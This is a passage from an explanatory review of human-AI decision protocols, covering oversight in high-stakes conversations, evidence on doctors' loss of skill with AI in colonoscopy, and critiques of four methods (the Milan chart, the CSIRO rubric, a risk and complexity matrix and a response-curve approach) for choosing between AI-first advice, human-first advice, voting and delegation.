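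Part of this pattern reversed for the highest-stakes tasks. People substantially reworked the output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks but only 52% of those about high-stakes tasks. Criticism also declined, while requests for explanation rose from 11% to 21%.

Shao and colleagues warn that this could weaken human oversight where it matters most. But they also describe the requests for explanation as people examining the output closely before relying on it, and the data fit either interpretation. High-stakes conversations were concentrated in legal and financial guidance, where many people may be seeking advice they can't assess or rewrite. If so, asking questions is the best they can do, and in the persuasion experiments that gave little protection against fluent wrong answers. The researchers also couldn't see what people did after the conversation, such as whether they took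 the draft contract to a lawyer.

### Loss of skill

Oversight depends on people who can still do the task. The most discussed evidence that routine AI help weakens this ability is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Afterwards they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

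The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 past procedures, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 examinations.

The drop is too large to attribute to chance alone, but something other than lost skill could explain it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

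A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured how often 13 doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm across 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
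| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after the AI than before it. The experienced doctors hardly changed, though a drop of about five points is within the margin of error.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when researchers measured their work on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may have lost little by stopping, since the AI hadn't improved their results and they may never have relied on it. Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who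 had trained with it later did better on quality measures, but they studied only six doctors.

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of an effect, but only over minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which 1,222 people solved arithmetic or reading problems. People who had AI help for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In the logic puzzles of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), later unaided performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompts people to think about how they are using the AI. People who got this feedback were less likely to simply take the AI's answers, and they did about as well on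 a later unaided test as people who had never had AI.

### Protocols that keep people in practice

Protocols differ greatly in how much independent reasoning they require, which matters if such reasoning is what preserves skill. AI-first advice requires none. With human-first advice, a doctor judges every case unaided, and the tie-break vote adds a second unaided judgement for each dispute. With delegation, people judge only the cases passed on to them, which may be too few and too unusual to maintain ordinary skill.

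Some researchers propose checking skill by regularly withholding the AI. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, define a rate of drift:

drift = (unaided score now − unaided score earlier) / time between the two tests

A radiologist who scored 85% in January and 82% in July would have a drift of −0.5 points a month. Di Santi and Florida tried this measure of drift only in a simulation. For a drop of three points to reach twice its standard error, each test would need about 1,200 scans, so a hospital could detect such a drop for a whole department but hardly for one doctor. The tests must also be equally hard. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* recommends comparing matched cases, because doctors tend to get more help on difficult ones.

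Withholding the AI could also harm the patients in the test. Human-first advice avoids this because the doctor's first answer can be scored as unaided work, and the doctor still sees the AI's answer before deciding. However, doctors who know that help is coming may put less effort into the first answer, which would make them look less skilled than they are.

### Does skill still matter if the AI is reliable?

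A reasonable objection is that patients need good results, whether or not their doctors can manage without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that a person and an AI are often more capable together, and that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests they don't cause a general loss of ability.

In colonoscopy, whether the objection holds depends on how much the AI helps and how often doctors have it. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 points. Suppose that using it also lowered doctors' detection rate by 6 points whenever they worked without it, as in Poland. Their overall rate would still rise if they used the AI in more than about 29% of examinations. But if the AI adds nothing for experienced doctors, as in Norway, there is no gain to offset any loss of skill.

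This calculation leaves out the doctor's role in catching the AI's mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, argues that trainees who learn only with AI may never acquire the unaided skill needed to recognise when it is wrong. How much this matters depends on the protocol. Where the AI decides alone and a failure would be obvious and easy to correct, an organisation can accept the loss of that skill. Where the law or the protocol relies on a person to overrule the AI, someone without the skill would have no basis for doing so.

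## Methods for choosing a protocol and how well they predict

An organisation usually has to choose a protocol before it knows how well its staff would do under each one. Trying them all would take too much time, so researchers have proposed quicker ways to choose. Some start from measurements of how accurate people and the AI are, and others start from a description of the task.

### The Milan chart

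Cabitza and colleagues designed a chart, based on five formulas, that uses three numbers: the accuracy of people working alone (h), the accuracy of the AI (m), and a measure of appropriate reliance (q). A designer finds the point for these numbers and reads off the protocol with the highest estimated accuracy.

| Protocol | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | h |
| AI alone | m |
| Tie-break vote | h² + 2h(1−h)m |
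| AI-first advice | the larger of q and m |
| Human-first advice | hm + [h(1−m) + (1−h)m] × q |

The formula for the vote assumes independent errors. In the formula for human-first advice, hm is the share of cases that the person and the AI both get right, the term in square brackets is the share on which they disagree, and q is the share of those disagreements that the person settles correctly. The reasoning for AI-first advice is that someone who copies every AI answer will be as accurate as the AI, and someone who chooses well when to follow it may do better.

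As in the earlier comparison, human-first advice does better than the vote only if people settle disagreements correctly more often than a tie-breaker would (q > h). For example, if people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, someone who settles 60% of disagreements correctly is right 81% of the time, compared with 86% for the vote.

Cabitza and colleagues also solve the vote's formula for the accuracy the AI needs. If experts are right 85% of the time and a hospital wants the vote to be right 90% of the time, an AI that is right about 70% of the time is enough.

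### Four medical studies

Cabitza and colleagues tested the chart on four studies of their own, in which doctors diagnosed past cases on a screen.

- **MRI:** 14 radiologists judged whether 240 knee scans were normal. They had AI-first advice on half of them and human-first advice on the other half.
- **ECG:** 44 medical professionals classified 20 electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The researchers randomly gave them either AI-first or human-first advice.
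- **X-ray:** 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 18 images, with human-first advice.
- **Endoscopy:** 256 specialists and trainees assessed up to 90 short videos of the gut, with human-first advice.

Only the X-ray study used a real AI. In the others, the researchers simulated one with a set accuracy.

A program simulated the tie-break vote by picking a random doctor and a random case, comparing the doctor's unaided answer with the AI's, and using another random doctor's answer if the two differed.

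| | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone (h) | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| AI (m) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Appropriate reliance (q) | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| AI-first advice, predicted | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| AI-first advice, observed | 0.84 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Human-first advice, predicted | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Human-first advice, observed | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
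| Tie-break vote, predicted | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Tie-break vote, simulated | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The protocol chosen using the chart was the most accurate in every study. Voting was the most accurate in three of them, though its lead over human-first advice on the X-rays was negligible. AI-first advice was the most accurate in the ECG study, where the readers were weakest and a tie-breaker was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

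### Why the right choice is weak evidence for the chart

The chart's estimates for human-first advice were wrong by 7 points for MRI, 12 for ECG and 11 for X-rays. The likely cause is the way Cabitza and colleagues define appropriate reliance. They add up four kinds of event, each as a share of all cases: switching from a wrong answer to right advice, keeping a right answer against wrong advice, growing more confident when the AI confirms a right answer, and growing less confident when it confirms a wrong one. The formula instead requires the share of disagreements that people settle correctly.

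*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, provides the data to check this. It gives counts of who was right before and after advice in seven datasets, which cover these four studies. Putting the share of correctly settled disagreements into the formula brings its estimates within three points of the results.

| | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
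|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements settled correctly | 49% | 55% | 86% | 55% |
| Human-first advice, predicted from this share | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Human-first advice, observed | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Most of the remaining error for X-rays comes from orthopaedists changing their answer even though the AI had agreed with it, which the formula does not account for. This happened in 26 of 288 judgements, and 16 of those changes were for the worse.

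However, correcting the reliance figure for ECG to 55% lowers the estimate for AI-first advice from 0.84 to 0.70, which is no better than the AI alone and far below the observed 0.82. Readers who are right 54% of the time alone would have to settle about 91% of disagreements correctly to reach 0.82. The AI-first group may have contained better readers, but this can't be checked because nobody recorded what they would have answered unaided.

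Another reason to doubt the formula for AI-first advice is that it takes the larger of q and m, which implies that a person with advice never does worse than the AI alone. In practice people often do, as the study of veterinary radiologists and the 2024 meta-analysis showed.

The match between the predicted and simulated votes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both come from the same unaided answers. It mainly shows that errors in these studies were close to independent. Independence is easier to achieve with a simulated AI, because its mistakes need not fall on the cases that doctors find hard. Correlated errors reduced the vote's accuracy in the six datasets of Berger and colleagues, and a hospital with a real AI should expect the same. The vote's margins of error are also too narrow, because Cabitza and colleagues calculated them from the number of simulated runs. More runs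 would shrink the margins even with no more doctors.

The chart was tested on the same studies that supplied its reliance figures. A proper test would measure reliance in one group of doctors and use it to predict the results of another group. The figures also may not carry over between protocols. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure appropriate reliance, lists 20 human-first set-ups and only four AI-first ones.

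The counts are still useful without any prediction. After a pilot with human-first advice, a hospital can compare two pairs of numbers. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, Campagner and colleagues prove that these comparisons settle the matter:

- The person with advice beats the AI alone if they keep right answers against wrong advice more often than they keep wrong answers against right advice.
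- The person with advice beats the person alone if they switch from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

People passed the test against their own unaided accuracy in all seven datasets, but the test against the AI in only three. Radiologists in the MRI study failed the test against the AI because they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 238 times and a correct answer despite wrong advice only 202 times.

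When two protocols are about equally accurate, Cabitza and colleagues suggest choosing the one less likely to make people lose skill or depend on the AI. For the X-rays, they would therefore choose human-first advice, even though it was slightly less accurate.

### The CSIRO rubric

The chart takes no account of the task apart from how often people and the AI get it right. Irons and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, went the other way and built a scoring sheet from the research on tasks and workers. It sorts ways of working into three modes, which Tariq and colleagues proposed in 2024:

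- **Automation:** the AI completes the task, including any decision, and may inform a person.
- **Augmentation:** the AI supplies information or a recommendation, and the person decides.
- **Collaboration:** the person and the AI go back and forth, each step building on the last, until they reach a decision.

The sheet has 18 questions. Eight concern the task, such as whether it involves a decision, how much its parts depend on one another, and whether it needs knowledge that isn't written down. Six concern workers, including their workload, their skills and the consequences of a mistake. The other four ask whether the organisation needs more scale, more efficiency, steady accuracy or something new.

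Irons and colleagues score an answer 0 if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a person involved, and 4 if it favours collaboration. They then weight the scores and add them up. Answers about excessive workload and high stakes count three times, and answers about ethical reasons for a human decision and workers' enjoyment of the task count twice.

Irons and colleagues suggest choosing collaboration over augmentation when cases are often novel, uncertainty is unmanageable, the parts of the task depend on one another in complex ways, or the work has to produce something new. They present these criteria as hypotheses because they found little evidence on when collaboration beats augmentation.

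They tried the rubric on three kinds of scientific work, after interviewing 24 experts about how they do it. Two researchers scored each step.

| Work | Step | Score | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing protein crystals | Choose the first conditions to try | 30 | Augmentation |
| | Recognise usable crystals | 24 | Augmentation |
| | Choose follow-up conditions | 35 | Collaboration |
| Annotating genomes | Find the genes | 35 | Collaboration |
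| | Work out what they do | 35 | Collaboration |
| | Check the data | 30 | Augmentation |
| Digitising biological specimens | Photograph specimens and labels | 16 | Automation |
| | Transcribe the labels | 25 | Augmentation |
| | Check the transcriptions | 29 | Augmentation |

The ranking is sensible, with routine photography at the bottom and open-ended experiments at the top. But Irons and colleagues identified the three groups after seeing the scores, and they did not check whether the work went better in the recommended mode. The scores are also fragile. The researchers initially gave opposite answers to about a fifth of the questions and settled the differences by discussion. Changing one answer about high stakes moves a task's total by six points, enough to raise it from 30 to 36, past the 35 that marked collaboration.

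Adding up the answers also lets several minor considerations outweigh a decisive one. The photography step was counted as high-stakes but still came out as a candidate for automation. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that an ethical reason to keep a person in charge may rule out automation regardless of the total score. They think the questions may be more useful as a list of things to find out than as a formula.

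The rubric leaves out how accurate the AI is, so a task gets the same score whether the AI is right 60% or 99% of the time. It also can't help decide whether people should make their own judgement before or after seeing the AI's advice, because both orders count as augmentation. The tie-break vote fits none of the three modes.

### The risk and complexity matrix

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, classify tasks mainly by how serious an error would be and how complex the task is. Three levels of each give nine combinations, which lead to three roles for the AI. It can act on its own, assist, or challenge the person's decision, which they call the adversarial role.

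| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | AI acts alone (approving routine leave) | AI and person develop ideas together (brainstorming) |
| High risk | AI does the work under strict human oversight (dispensing medicines) | Person leads and AI challenges the decision (medical diagnosis) |

Unlike the rubric, the adversarial role implies an order of judging. An AI can only challenge a decision the person has already formed, so this role amounts to human-first advice with counterarguments. Afroogh and colleagues also let people's preferences override the matrix. For example, parents may want to read bedtime stories themselves, however well a machine does it.

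Nobody has tested the matrix, and part of its support is weak. It draws on Dai and Singh's study of when to use AI for patients at low, intermediate and high risk. They favoured using AI as a first filter for low-risk patients, as a second opinion for high-risk patients, and sometimes not at all for those in between. In their study, risk seems to mean how likely a patient is to be ill, but in the matrix it means how much harm an error would do. A patient who is very unlikely to have cancer can still be badly harmed if a cancer is missed.

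Afroogh and colleagues also contradict themselves. They hold that no task justifies leaving AI out completely, yet they recommend leaving it out for uncertain patients at intermediate risk. The matrix can't resolve this because, like the rubric, it doesn't account for the AI's accuracy.

### Predicting from people's response to the AI's confidence

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, use one experiment to predict the accuracy of several designs and a second to test the predictions. Their AI gives a calibrated probability x that the answer is yes, so on its own it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. They measure V(x), the probability that a person gets the case right after seeing x.

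The method has four steps:

1. Show people the AI's probability on many cases and record how often they are right at each value of x.
2. Let the AI decide wherever its own accuracy is higher than V(x).
3. Send the other cases to people, with the AI's probability or with less information, depending on the shape of V.
4. Average over all cases to predict the accuracy of the whole design.

The key assumption is that V depends only on the probability people see. This means they do equally well whether a stated 70% stands for cases that are all at 70% or for an even mix of cases at 50% and 90%. If this holds, one curve is enough to predict how well untested designs will perform.

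In the first experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, while seeing the probability GPT-4o assigned to each. Participants could look things up, but GPT-4o had no internet access.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
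| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when the AI's probability was between about 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The best design was therefore to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give the rest to people, along with the AI's probability. The second experiment tested this and four other designs on new participants, who each judged 40 statements.

| Design | Predicted | Observed |
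|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

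Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The largest error was for people without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for them. Predicting from people's unaided accuracy, as learning to defer does, would have been much less accurate for people who saw advice. For statements in the lowest of the three levels, that approach predicts 61% accuracy, but people who saw advice were right 73% of the time.

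Nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

Because V describes people and not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of a better model without recruiting more people. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right on 86.4% of statements alone. The best design using it would reach 86.7% and send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. If people decided every statement with the new model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people respond to a stated probability in the same way whichever model it comes from, which the experiments did not test.

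The method covers only questions with a known right answer and a fixed set of options. Information flows only from the AI to the person, which excludes voting, human-first advice and dialogue. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this restriction matters little, since the best statistical combination of the AI's probabilities and people's own assessments reached 75.3%, hardly more than their best design. But those people had already seen the AI's probability, so the comparison doesn't include independent human judgements.

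A tie-break vote might be more accurate. With people right 68.9% of the time and the AI 73.3%, the vote would be right about 79% of the time if their errors were independent. Correlated errors would reduce or eliminate that advantage. The vote would also need 1.41 human judgements per statement, about three times the 0.45 in the best design.

V has to be measured on the people who will do the work. The online participants lost accuracy mainly because they overrated their own knowledge, and 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight. Measuring the curve also takes a lot of data. The first experiment collected 45,030 judgements, far more than most hospital departments could gather for a pilot.

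### Three tasks, four methods

Applied to the same tasks, the methods often lead to different protocols.

| | Screening images | Awarding a grant | Directing an emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan chart | Tie-break vote | No sound inputs | No sound inputs |
| CSIRO rubric | Augmentation | Augmentation or collaboration | Collaboration |
| Risk and complexity matrix | AI under oversight, or AI as challenger | AI proposes, people decide | AI as challenger |
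| Response curve V | AI decides clear scans, radiologists the rest | No sound inputs | Usable only for single forecasts |

**Screening images.** Suppose radiologists are right on 80% of a set of test scans and the AI on 85%, and radiologists settle 60% of disagreements correctly. By the chart's formulas, the vote reaches 91%, and the next best option, human-first advice, reaches just over 85%. The response curve would more likely lead to delegation. The results differ because the chart has no formula for delegation, which divides up the cases, and the curve describes one person, so it can't represent the second reader in the vote. A hospital could use the vote if it had enough radiologists, but might otherwise have to delegate.

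Both methods also need adjusting for breast screening, because fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer. Someone who always answered "no cancer" would be more than 99% accurate. An AI that maximised accuracy would clear even a scan with a 10% probability of cancer, because it would be right nine times out of ten. If a missed cancer counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the hospital should recall the woman whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Agarwal and colleagues allow for goals other than accuracy, but the hospital would then have to measure how much harm people's errors do at each probability, not just how often people are right.

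The rubric leads to augmentation because the stakes, the need for accuracy and the radiologists' unwritten knowledge outweigh the pressure of case volume. The result from the matrix depends on whether screening is labelled a routine check, which calls for an AI under supervision, or diagnosis, which calls for an AI that challenges the radiologist afterwards. These protocols have nearly opposite orders of judging, and the label is the only basis for choosing between them in the matrix.

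**Awarding a grant.** A funder can't measure how often reviewers are right, since nobody learns what the rejected projects would have achieved. Using its own panels' past decisions as the right answers would reward an AI for repeating the panels' habits, including any bias against unusual ideas. For example, suppose single reviewers match those decisions 75% of the time, and an AI trained on them matches 92%. By the chart's formulas, the vote scores 91% and the AI alone 92%, so the funder would seem to do best without reviewers.

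The rubric and the matrix can still be used here because neither requires known right answers. High stakes, uncodified knowledge and applicants' wish for a human decision all favour keeping people involved. Under the matrix, a complex task with moderate consequences calls for AI to propose and people to decide.

The rubric also counts uncertainty and the need for new ideas towards collaboration, which is questionable for grants. Irons and colleagues reason that dialogue can bring in more information when uncertainty stays high. That works for finding out whether another laboratory has already tried the experiment, but not whether an original project will succeed, which nobody can know yet. The rubric measures how much uncertainty there is, but not whether it can be reduced.

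A commander directing the response to a chemical spill makes a series of decisions that depend on one another, and the situation changes too fast to collect a second opinion on each. The chart and the response curve don't suit these decisions because both require separate cases with the same kind of answer. The curve could still help with one recurring forecast, such as whether the fumes will reach a given street within an hour, because the answer soon becomes known.

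The rubric and the matrix both apply, but they conflict. Novel cases, unmanageable uncertainty and complex dependence are three of the rubric's four signs of collaboration. In the matrix, high risk and high complexity call for an AI that challenges the commander's decisions. The rubric starts from how the parts of the work fit together, while the matrix starts from how much harm a bad decision would do.

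Neither method accounts for the time available. Every challenge and every turn of a dialogue takes up the commander's attention. In the simulated spill, a commander who could only accept or reject the AI's plans reported a heavier load than people working without AI. The rubric makes this worse by giving excessive workload triple weight towards automation, so a busier control room moves the score closer to the mode that leaves the commander least able to take over. Irons and colleagues are considering adding a question about errors that need a quick human takeover, which would push the score the other way.

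The methods conflict less when they are applied to each step instead of the whole job, as in the CSIRO trial, where the three steps of digitising specimens did not all use the same mode. Software could gather sensor readings by itself, the AI and the logistics officer could work out routes together, and the AI could challenge only the few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as ordering an evacuation. The steps still depend on one another, so somebody has to notice when a new route makes the evacuation order out of date.
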